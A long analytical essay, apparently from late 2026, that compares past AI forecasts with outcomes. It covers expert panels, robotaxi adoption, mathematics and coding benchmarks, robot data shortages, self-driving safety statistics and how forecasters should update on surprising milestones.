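The survey also included questions on whether OpenAI's risk ratings for its own models would rise. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, almost the same as for answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could resolve that question.

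People who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than people who expected it later. They scored −0.014 on average, against +0.059 for the later group (higher is better). This difference is tiny, since individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and it was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.39).

The AI Futures Project, which helped analyse the survey, is known for a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. According to its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the forecasters were about right on benchmarks and had a median HLMI date of 2030, which would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. But forecasters who gave later dates predicted the benchmarks equally well, so the results support those dates just as much.

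One reason is that people can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about what they mean, and a year of results cannot settle that disagreement. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expected AGI around 2031, while Ege Erdil, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away. According to Epoch AI, an important part of their disagreement is over how closely benchmarks track progress towards general AI.

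Some people who expected HLMI early were also good forecasters. Three of the project's staff ranked 10th, 16th and 41st of 413 on the leaderboard.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to study how people respond when events prove them wrong, which a one-time survey cannot show. LEAP has questioned the same people roughly every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. Experts get $2,000 a year for taking part, and spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

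For most quantities, each expert gives a median and a range, which let Murphy and colleagues separate disagreement between experts from the uncertainty each expert expressed. Disagreement and uncertainty each accounted for about half of the total variation, so a panel median can make a group look much more settled than it is.

### Three scenarios for 2030, with robots in each

One question in the first survey described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. Each combined office work, science, art, cars and robots:

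| Scenario | Science | Household robots | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | No Level 5 |
| Moderate | AI laboratories, with human assistants, make rapid but not revolutionary advances | Do these chores in any US home as well as most people, without help | Level 5 taxis exist |
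| Rapid | AI compresses years of research into months or less | Also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world, better than most people | Level 5 taxis also drive off-road |

Scenarios that combine these subjects are hard to judge when the subjects progress at different speeds. By November 2026, AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which already contradicts the slow scenario's account of science, at least for mathematics. Household robots had barely reached the slow scenario's standard, and no Level 5 car existed. If this continues until 2030, panelists will have to decide whether progress in mathematics counts for more than progress in household robotics. The institute had anticipated uneven progress and told people to pick the best overall match, but it did not say how to weigh the parts. The panel's separate survey on robotics, answered before the spring of 2026, avoids this problem.

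The scenarios also did not include one in which AI hardly improved. Anyone who expected that had to choose "slow", even though it included robots that nobody could buy in 2025. Murphy and colleagues nevertheless initially described the slow scenario as a plateau near current capabilities.

Critics found a more serious error. The institute had reported 23% as the chance of rapid progress, but the average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would choose that scenario in December 2030.

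Two experts can give the same answer to this question while holding very different beliefs. Suppose one is sure that progress will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will vote for "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone votes for "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to. Only the second belief matches what the paper reported. The second expert would also answer 23% if she gave the average vote she expects, but zero if she gave the most likely vote.

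The institute asked about votes because no outside measurement can determine which scenario the world most resembles, but it can count votes in 2030 and reward people who predicted them well. It kept the question and corrected only the description of the result. The new wording, quoted in a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, is accurate but much less useful for judging how likely rapid progress is.

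### Robotaxis: 7.3% or 2.2%

The robotaxi question was much more concrete. Panelists forecast what share of US ride-hailing trips would take place in Level 4 vehicles in 2027 and 2030. The institute gave them a starting point of 0.27% for the end of 2024, which it calculated by dividing Waymo's roughly 36,000 daily rides by an estimated 13.6 million daily ride-hailing trips.

The median expert forecast 7.3% for 2027 and 20% for 2030. Reaching 7.3% would require the share to triple every year for three years. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on the panel, forecast 2.2% and 17.3%. He explains his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*:

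1. He checked whether SAE, the body that defines Level 4, was likely to change the definition before 2030, and whether companies would publish enough data to settle the question.
2. He looked at how other technologies had spread. Use typically grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and he thought robotaxis were about to enter the fast phase.
3. He used Waymo's figures and an analysis by Goldman Sachs to estimate that rides were doubling each year. Three doublings of 0.27% give 2.2%, and six give 17.3%.
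4. He imagined that his forecast had failed and asked why. It might be too low if regulators were relaxed and Elon Musk managed to turn existing Teslas into robotaxis. It might be too high if an accident led to a regulatory backlash.

Mayland suspected that other panelists had given too little weight to factories, investment and local rules. He compared AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because companies still have to expand city by city after the technology works. He also warned that one year without growth would halve his numbers, to 1.1% and 8.6%.

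If the ride-hailing market is still about the size it was in 2024, Waymo's half a million or so weekly rides in November 2026 were a little over 0.5% of trips, and Tesla and Zoox are too small to add much. In a market that size, reaching Mayland's 2.2% in 2027 would take about 2.1 million robotaxi rides a week, roughly four times Waymo's number. Reaching the median expert's 7.3% would take nearly 7 million, which would require a fleet of more than 50,000 cars if each gave as many rides as Waymo's 3,800 or so do now.

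The median expert will therefore almost certainly prove much too optimistic about 2027. Mayland should be closer, but his forecast also looks too high. One reason is that the institute mistakenly dated the starting point to the end of 2024 when the ride count it used was from April 2025. Yearly doubling from April 2025 gives only about 1.2% by the middle of 2027. Growth has also been slower than he assumed, since Waymo's weekly rides took about a year and a half to double from 250,000. California's freeway ban in November 2026 is the kind of regulatory setback he had in mind, though it did not stop rides on ordinary streets.

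The experts' forecasts were spread widely enough to include such a result. Murphy and colleagues combined the experts' ranges into a forecast with a 25% chance that the 2027 figure would be below 2.7% and a 25% chance that it would be above 20.1%, which would need about 19 million rides a week.

### Forecasts overtaken within months

The panel was too cautious about software and mathematics. In spring 2025 the best score on FrontierMath in Epoch AI's own testing was 19%, and the median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030. By the end of 2025 the best score was about 41%. Nearly two fifths of the expected gain came in about eight months, although the remaining problems may be harder.

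The coding forecast became outdated even faster. The median expert had forecast a LiveCodeBench Pro score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost immediately. The Forecasting Research Institute says the question will now resolve at 33% or higher, however models do on later problems.

But that score comes from only 15 hard problems, according to a reader's comment. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while earlier models had solved three between them, with no single model solving more than one. With so few problems, GPT-5.2's true success rate on such problems could plausibly be from about 12% to 62%. The forecast was clearly too low for the question as the institute will score it, but the evidence that models had gained five years of expected ability is weaker.

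The panel also forecast the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, as measured by METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR defines a task's length as the time it takes skilled people, then finds the length at which a model has a given success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours.

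On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. More than four fifths of the increase that experts had expected by December had already happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

The median expert in the same survey gave a model an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028. METR estimated in 2025 that task length had been doubling about every seven months. At that pace, going from 3.1 hours to eight would take about ten months, until early 2027. Superforecasters had been more sceptical about AI than experts in 2022, but their forecast on this question was closer to the trend.

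AI systems were also catching up with human forecasters. ForecastBench, another project of the institute, compares AI systems' accuracy with that of superforecasters from 2024. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat this standard by 2028, and the median expert expected it to do so by 2030. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July the institute had announced that the best AI agents had probably matched skilled forecasters. This meant only that the difference was too small to detect, so AI had not yet beaten the standard as the survey respondents expected. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

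Beating the benchmark would not necessarily make AI a better forecaster in general. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) lists panelists' objections. Many questions are about weather, sport or share prices, where access to data helps more than judgement. The institute also tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one may eventually pass the mark by luck. Good Judgment has a reason to stress these objections because it sells human superforecasters' work, but they are reasonable.

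### How far the panel moved by spring 2026

After nine months, the institute repeated one of its first questions, which was how important AI would be by 2040. The scale runs from 5, for a product such as a leading brand of windscreen wipers, to 10, for something as momentous as the rise of humans. Electricity is an 8 and the Industrial Revolution a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants moved by no more than one point. These changes are modest given that AI had progressed faster than several of the panel's forecasts over the period, though AI's impact on society also depends on how people use it.

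The panel also forecast AGI under a demanding definition. A commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AGI counts as achieved when more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

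The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the event does not happen this century. With that chance included, an expert who gave exactly the median answers would not reach even odds until the late 2050s. The date is not comparable with the HLMI dates from the AI Impacts surveys, because this definition excludes physical work and so should be easier to meet.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the two-year rule

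In August and September 2025 the panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of these seven problems. Only one, the Poincaré conjecture, had been solved by the time of the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median probabilities as 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was almost the same.

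AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six remaining problems, 14 months after the survey closed. The hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that describes how prime numbers are distributed.

Some panelists who gave low probabilities argued that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a mathematician can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem without solving it. Some thought language models could not produce the necessary new concepts and that AI would need an entirely new design. Others noted that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Panelists who gave higher probabilities pointed out that mathematical proofs can be checked, which helps in training AI, and that models were improving quickly. Many also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January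 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. The proof is strong evidence against the claim that AI could not contribute to such work.

But the forecast question resolves only when there is a credible report from the Clay institute that somebody has found a solution, not when mathematicians accept the proof. Under the institute's prize rules, the solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. The wait gives them time to find errors. For the Poincaré conjecture, more than seven years passed between publication and the award. The forecast question does not explicitly require the institute to award the prize, so an earlier statement might be enough, but Mayland and many other panelists assumed that the prize rules would apply.

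On that reading, the question for 2027 will resolve "no", because a solution would have had to be in print by the end of 2025. Mayland noticed this and put the chance of a "yes" at 2%. The median expert said 10%, which suggests that many experts had not read the rules or did not think they applied. Both forecasts will get good Brier scores (0.0004 and 0.01), even though the event they called unlikely had, in the ordinary sense, happened more than a year before the deadline.

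The question for 2030 could still resolve yes or no. It will resolve yes only if the proof is published by the end of 2028 and the Clay institute then acts much faster than it did for the Poincaré conjecture. If the institute doesn't act that fast, the median expert's 20% will score 0.04 and Mayland's 40% will score a worse 0.16, even though he was closer about the mathematics.

The 20% also combines two judgements, how likely AI was to find a proof and how likely the Clay institute was to accept it in time, and we cannot separate them from the panel's answers. An expert who saw a 50% chance of a published proof by 2028, and a 40% chance that the institute would then accept it by 2030, should have said 20%. An expert who ignored the rules and gave AI only a 20% chance of finding a proof in time would have said the same, even though the first expert had a fairly good idea of how fast AI mathematics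 was moving.

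## Why the forecasts missed in both directions

No single bias explains these misses, because experts overrated machines in some cases and underrated them in others. Ford expected to have a driverless car in 2021 and did not, while AI researchers predicted that machines would reach Putnam-level mathematics 25 years later than they did.

Forecasts mostly set dates too late for software milestones, such as mathematics and hacking tests, and too early for machines working in the physical world, such as robotaxis and laundry robots. Levy and Murnane's claim about driving is the main exception, because it was too pessimistic about a physical task.

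### Better data, faster chips

Levy and Murnane assumed that programmers would keep writing the rules, and weed researchers who preferred hand-chosen leaf measurements to neural networks made a similar assumption. Both groups were wrong because machines began learning from examples instead.

A good forecast in 2004 required believing that an existing, unfashionable method would work far better with more examples and faster chips. Researchers had largely worked out the ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s, as *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out, but image recognition improved sharply only around 2012, after people began running neural networks on graphics chips. Labelled data had grown too. ImageNet, the photo collection that drove much of this early progress, now holds 14,197,122 images, and *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* describes it as part of a shift from better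 algorithms to better data.

The superforecasters who in 2022 gave a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold made a different mistake. Neural networks were already the standard method and remained so, but these forecasters underrated how much language models would gain from more computing power and better training. The panelists who thought AI would need an entirely new design before it could help with a Millennium problem made the same mistake.

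Forecasting from computing power is also unreliable. In *The Universal Robot*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1991) expected computers to become a thousand times more powerful within a decade. He thought a billion calculations a second would be enough for a general-purpose robot, which he expected between about 2000 and 2010. It would clean bathrooms, cook meals from fresh ingredients, weed lawns and fetch goods in warehouses. Desktop computers reached that speed about when he expected. By then robots were also fetching warehouse shelves, but only in buildings laid out for them, and no single machine could do the other tasks on his list.

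Moravec (1998) recalls an even bolder argument from around the late 1970s, that a crash programme could reach humanlike performance in as little as ten years by linking computers together. In 1991 he estimated that matching a whole brain would take ten trillion calculations a second. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) puts the figure 10 to 1,000 times higher, which is about what one leading AI chip could do in 2024. Laboratories had thousands of those chips by then, but robots still could not fold shirts as fast as a shop assistant.

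### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is the observation that reasoning is easier for machines than seeing and moving. By 1965 computers could prove theorems in geometry and solve calculus problems. But when researchers connected cameras and robot arms to computers in the early 1970s, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. *Robots That Rove* (Moravec, 1984) describes a mobile robot called the Stanford Cart, which computed for about 15 minutes before each one-metre move and took five hours to cross a large room.

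In 1991, two computers at Carnegie Mellon played chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would still have been complex and unreliable.

Moravec explained this by evolution:

1. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became very efficient at both.
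2. Every healthy person has these skills, so people don't notice how difficult they are.
3. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain does it poorly.
4. A machine therefore has much less to match in reasoning than in perception.

He estimated that an average computer in 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess or proving theorems, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

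Moravec's paradox is consistent with the largest error in the 2016 survey, whose respondents expected AI to fold laundry decades before it could do top-level mathematics. Moravec had written 25 years earlier that reasoning programs should be "quite superhuman" in 40 years, or about 2031. His date now looks much more accurate than the survey's date of 2066 for AI routinely proving publishable theorems.

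Moravec's argument that ancient skills are hard to automate doesn't explain why seeing and running came before folding a shirt. Both are ancient skills, yet machine vision improved dramatically after 2012, and in 2026 a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon faster than any person has.

Erdil also finds the evolutionary explanation incomplete, because communication is an old skill too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds a second condition, that being better at the skill must have greatly helped an animal survive and reproduce. Running also meets that condition, so his version does not explain the race. He treats the amount of training data as a separate factor.

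Erdil's version offers a practical test. If the best people are far better at something than the median person, evolution probably hasn't optimized humans for it, and machines should master it sooner. Most adults walk about equally well, for example, but mathematicians differ enormously in what they achieve. In December 2024 Erdil expected mathematics, scientific research and software engineering to be among the earlier jobs AI would take on, and plumbing, car repair and surgery to come later. Progress in mathematics and coding over the next two years fit that order.

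*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers lose interest in tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of an image, and mostly avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they seem to confirm the paradox.

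This is a strong objection to treating the paradox as a law, but the essay goes too far in saying that the paradox has no predictive power. Applying it to the 2016 survey would have moved the forecast for mathematics earlier and those for laundry and Lego later, improving all three. It would also have moved the forecast for the 5-kilometre race later, making that one worse.

The essay suggests instead that machines reason well in subjects where their answers can be checked quickly and accurately, and badly in subjects where they can't. A chess program can play millions of games and get the result of each one immediately, but nobody can give an AI instant, accurate verdicts on millions of legal arguments. Mathematics is closer to chess because software can check formal proofs, which could explain the early results in mathematics without appealing to evolution.

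### Plenty of text, little robot data

Another explanation for the gap between mathematics and laundry is that companies had far more data for training language models than robots. People had already written the text on the web for other purposes. Robot data usually comes from people steering robots by remote control, and *HumanScale* (2026) notes that somebody has to supply the robot, the operator, the task and the setting.

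In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of contained about one year of recordings.

Unlike Moravec's, this explanation accounts for the running robot. Goldberg writes that simulated practice works well for robots that walk or fly but is unreliable for handling objects. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water, and simulators do not model friction and soft materials that precisely. Developers of a running robot can therefore generate practice easily in simulation, while developers of a laundry robot need much more real-world practice. Examples for weeding machines and cars were also easy to collect, since people can photograph fields and record themselves driving.

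Experiments by the start-up Generalist support the data explanation more directly. In Generalist's *GEN-1* (2026), robots packed phones, folded boxes and serviced robot vacuum cleaners. An earlier model averaged 19% success when it learned each task from scratch, and 64% when it had first trained on a large collection of recordings. GEN-1 reached 99%, with about an hour of robot data per task. The jump from 19% to 64% is stronger evidence for the role of data, because GEN-1 also had better algorithms. These are the company's own results on tasks it chose, and it says that other tasks did not reach 99%.

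Goldberg calculated that at the current rate, collecting enough data for a general-purpose robot would take 100,000 years. He was arguing for other ways to collect data, and the rate soon rose. The one year of data in his calculation is close to the 10,000 hours that *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives for π0, a well-known robot model. Generalist had more than 500,000 hours, or about 57 years, by April 2026. Three months later, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) described a separate collection of over 100,000 hours.

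Most of these newer recordings contain no robot. Generalist put wearable devices on people, and Xiaomi used handheld grippers. The method may work well, since HumanScale reports that first-person video of people can be better than real-robot data for the first stage of training. But when Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* announced that robotics was "No Longer Limited By Data", the company had 270,000 hours of data, or 31 years, which is still tiny compared with 100,000 years.

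Data scarcity helps explain why robots lagged, but it is a poor basis for predicting dates. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* starts with one robot collecting ten useful pieces of data a second. That robot would need more than 6,000 years to match the two trillion pieces used to train the language model Llama 2, or about 70,000 years after allowing for idle time and repetitive work.

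The post then assumes 1,000 robots, with ten years of simulation and ten years of human video for every robot-year. It divides by ten twice, once for each extra source, and gets 0.7 years. But if the three kinds of data should be added instead, each robot-year brings 21 years of data, and the answer is 3.3 years. Nobody knows how well one kind of data can replace another, or whether a robot needs as much data as a language model.

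Roboticists also disagree about whether data will be enough. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports on a debate, moderated by Goldberg, about whether the field's future lies in code or data. Goldberg wants companies to combine learning with older engineering methods to make robots reliable enough to sell, then collect data as the robots work. His company, Ambi Robotics, gathered 22 years of data this way in four years of sorting parcels, so he has both evidence for the approach and a commercial interest in it.

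### How much a clean record proves

The harder problem for driverless cars was rare failures, which a demonstration is too short to reveal. A shortage of data is a weaker explanation for the missed dates, because Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously by 2015.

Suppose a car has a probability *F* of failing in any given mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *F*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*Fn*) when *F* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *Fn* is about 3. So after *n* clean miles, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The same rule works for shirts or boxes:

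| Record without a failure | Failure rate it rules out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 86 T-shirts folded in a row by GEN-1 | More than about 1 in 29 |
| 1,000 miles | More than 1 per 333 miles |
| 140,000 miles | More than 1 per 47,000 miles |
| 300 million miles | More than 1 per 100 million miles |

Google announced in 2010 that its self-driving cars had driven 140,000 miles. They had driven only 1,000 miles without any intervention. Even 140,000 miles without a failure would have shown only that failures were rarer than one per 47,000 miles. American drivers have about one death per 100 million miles, so showing that a car is at least as safe takes some 300 million miles without a death.

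In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used the more exact rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated a distance of 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would probably still fail the test, because it would average three deaths over that distance.

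Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes far longer. It requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet matches that rate. This is why Waymo could show a large reduction in injuries after 56.7 million miles but not whether its cars prevent deaths.

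A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* asked why the test fleet should have only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, testing would take 14 years instead of 400. The calculation is correct, but the company would have to put 100,000 cars on the road before knowing how often they kill people. Waymo now drives about 50 million miles a quarter, so it covers the 275 million miles in less than a year and a half. But it keeps changing its software, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

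Someone who took a smooth ride in a Google car in 2012 learned almost nothing about whether the car would cause a death every million miles or every 100 million. People who judged the technology by such rides could easily conclude it was nearly finished.

Mathematics milestones come early and self-driving milestones late because a single correct proof can be enough, but a car has to drive reliably. If a system finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one in 300 attempts, and a proof checker can identify it. A car that fails in 1% of its miles has the same chance of failing at least once in 300 miles.

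This explanation also fits the farm sprayers, whose mistakes do little harm. It doesn't fit laundry folding, where mistakes are harmless too but robots still missed the milestone, mainly because they were slow.

### From demonstration to product

Moravec complained in 1991 that every fashionable approach to robotics produced "some simple showcase demonstrations, then bogs down on real problems". Yet he made the mistake of relying on such demonstrations in his own forecast for 2000 to 2010, which cited laboratory prototypes that could climb stairs or hold an egg.

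Robot demonstrations are unusually hard for outsiders to judge, because often all they can see is a video that the company picked. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* explains that recorded data cannot show whether a robot would finish a task, because the robot's small errors add up and change what happens next. Researchers can choose among many simulators and report results from the ones that suit their model. Real trials are slow because someone has to reset everything after each run, and the big humanoid companies have little to gain from competing in public.

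Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that people make bad predictions because they confuse four processes that run at different speeds:

1. **Research.** A new idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Researchers published the first mathematical models of neurons in 1943, but deep networks did not take over image labelling until 2012.
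2. **Hype.** Publicity can build in months. Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, and about a year later they were on most buses that carried AI advertising.
3. **Deployment at scale.** Going from a well-engineered product to mass use takes 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware. Brooks first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987, and robotaxis are still a tiny share of American cars.
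4. **Changing the economy.** This takes more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use, as with domestic electricity and shipping containers.

Zimmer showed this confusion when he expected Lyft to go from tests in two cities to mostly driverless rides within five years. The expert panel probably made a milder version of the same mistake in its robotaxi forecast for 2027.

Brooks's distinction between stages is more convincing than the lengths he gives for them. He chose his own examples, his research stage can last 10 years or 60, and ChatGPT reached mass use within months. His scheme also explains little about forecasts that predicted milestones too late. A proof needs no factory or supply chain, so a mathematical milestone can count as soon as someone has checked the result.

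Commercial incentives also push forecast dates earlier. Musk, Zimmer and Ford's Mark Fields all ran companies that benefited when investors believed in driverless cars. But researchers who weren't selling trucks were probably too optimistic about driverless trucks in 2016, and Urmson predicted a phase-in of 30 to 50 years while running a self-driving company. Incentives can also favour later dates, as they may have when Amazon played down warehouse automation in 2019.

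Cost, regulation and manufacturing explain a different set of cases. Amazon reportedly dropped its Blue Jay robot because it was expensive and complicated to make. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after safety incidents, and California's regulator banned those rides in November. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review lists high costs, energy inefficiency and safety among the obstacles to humanoids. Such obstacles explain much less about Musk's misses. Tesla was already building and selling the cars it promised to turn into robotaxis, but it lacked software that could drive them unsupervised. Nor do these obstacles explain the laundry forecast, which was only about whether a rich laboratory could build the robot.

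### Did expertise help?

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined whether experts forecast AI differently from amateurs. Armstrong (2012), in *AI timeline predictions*, describes 257 predictions, 95 of which gave some kind of date for human-level AI. He attributed 62 to experts and 33 to amateurs such as journalists and writers, and found very little difference between the two groups. Over a third of all the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Predictions whose dates had already passed looked much like those still open, which made Armstrong suspect that the newer ones shared the same biases.

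Only six of the 37 predictions that Sotala checked fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data do not support the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time for them to see it.

Armstrong warned that he had made some arbitrary choices. Few people had given a year by which they saw a 50% chance of AI, so he used the midpoint of any range they gave. He also did not adjust dates given for weaker or stronger kinds of AI. One reader pointed out that people who expect AI soon are more likely to talk about it in public.

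In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported that the comparison between experts and amateurs relied on a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded how people had reached their predictions, not whether they were experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. This dataset therefore does not support the famous finding that experts do no better than amateurs.

Even a correct comparison would have shown only that two groups gave similar dates, not that they were equally accurate. The 2022 tournament is better evidence because many of its questions now have answers. Its experts were less wrong about AI than the superforecasters, though no more accurate across all the questions. Knowing the subject seems to have helped a little, but not enough to prevent large errors.

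### The forecasts people remember

The best-known forecasts are a poor sample because a striking failure makes a better story than an accurate guess. Suppose 80 of 100 forecasts turn out about right and 20 badly wrong, and writers mention each accurate one once and each wrong one ten times. Then 200 of the 280 mentions, or 71%, will be of wrong forecasts, even though only 20% of the forecasts were wrong.

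Writers also make forecasts more striking as they repeat them. They dropped Levy and Murnane's "at present" and left out Urmson's five-year prediction of small deployments. A headline changed Amazon's "at least ten years" to "a decade away".

Collections of dated predictions can also make a period look more optimistic than it was. Armstrong notes that many people in the early decades of computing said AI was impossible, but they do not appear on his graph because they gave no date.

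Lists made before anyone knew the outcomes are much better evidence, although someone still had to choose the items. On the 2016 survey's full list, researchers were about right on how many tasks machines would manage within ten years but badly wrong about the order, so shifting all their forecasts earlier or later would not have fixed their largest errors.

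## Whether surprises should change estimates of when transformative AI arrives

By November 2026, AI had solved important open problems in mathematics, but no robot could fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant and no car could drive itself everywhere. People who expect transformative AI soon can cite the mathematics, while those who expect it much later can cite the robots and cars. Each result supports a view only to the extent that it was more likely if that view is right than if it is wrong.

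### From 30% to 46% and back to 33%

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that transformative AI will arrive by 2035 (the early view) and a 70% chance that it will come later or never. She picks a milestone, such as AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by a certain date. She thinks this has a 60% chance if the early view is right and a 30% chance if it is wrong. AI wins the gold in time, so her new estimate for the early view is

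(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.39 ≈ 46%

She had given a laundry-folding robot the same two chances of arriving by its own date, but the date passes without one. The chance of that was 40% under the early view and 70% otherwise, so her estimate falls:

(0.46 × 0.4) / (0.46 × 0.4 + 0.54 × 0.7) ≈ 33%

The arithmetic is quicker with odds. A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7. The gold medal was twice as likely under the early view, which doubles the odds to 6 to 7. The missing robot was four sevenths as likely, which changes the odds to 24 to 49, or a 33% chance. Statisticians call these multipliers likelihood ratios.

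How surprising an event feels is a poor guide to its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the event is if transformative AI arrives early than if it doesn't. An event with a 1% chance in both cases would be very surprising, but it shouldn't change anyone's estimate. An event with a 90% chance if transformative AI arrives early and a 60% chance if it doesn't would surprise few people, but it should raise a 30% estimate of early arrival to 39%.

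A forecaster who counts only the early milestones will raise her estimate far too much. With three early milestones and three late ones like those above, counting only the early ones would take her from 30% to 77%, while counting all six would take her to 39%. People can easily make this mistake without noticing, because a proof is reported when it appears, while another year without robots assembling a large Lego set is not.

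Multiplying the ratios also assumes that each result is independent evidence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that AI had solved hundreds of important open mathematics problems by October 2026. These solutions mostly reflect the same surprise, which is how good AI has become at mathematics. Someone who doubled their odds for each of ten solutions would raise a 30% estimate to more than 99%.

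### Expecting to be surprised

Before the Olympiad, the forecaster can work out how each result would change her estimate. On her numbers, the gold has a 39% chance and would raise her estimate to 46%, while a miss has a 61% chance and would lower it to 20%. The average of the two estimates, weighted by their chances, is 30%.

So she cannot consistently say "30%, but I expect that to go up". If she expects her estimate to rise on average, she should raise it now. Her forecast for the milestone must also be consistent with her estimate. If she gives the gold a 50% chance overall, 60% if the early view is right and 30% if it is wrong, she must already believe the early view with 67% probability.

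The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published in November 2026. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and many forecasters moved their dates earlier. Mowshowitz wrote that many of them seemed to be "fixing their failure to update previously". He thought people should have expected such a report because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing a fast internal pace. His criticism is fair to anyone who had believed the companies. But the companies gain from seeming to move fast, so a forecaster who doubted them could reasonably wait for an outside estimate.

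Expectations in the field have also changed more sharply than the technology. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, people shortened their estimates after OpenAI's first reasoning models in late 2024, grew sceptical during 2025, and in early 2026 suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. It argues that AI had meanwhile just been getting a bit more useful every month. If so, many forecasters were overreacting to individual releases.

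### Brooks's argument from driving

In May 2019, with car companies pushing back their dates, Brooks argued that general AI must be much further off than most experts thought:

1. An AI with human-level general intelligence could drive a car at least as well as a person.
2. Cars that can drive themselves anywhere are 30 to 50 years away.
3. So human-level general AI is at least 30 to 50 years away, and probably further, since driving is only a small part of what people can do.

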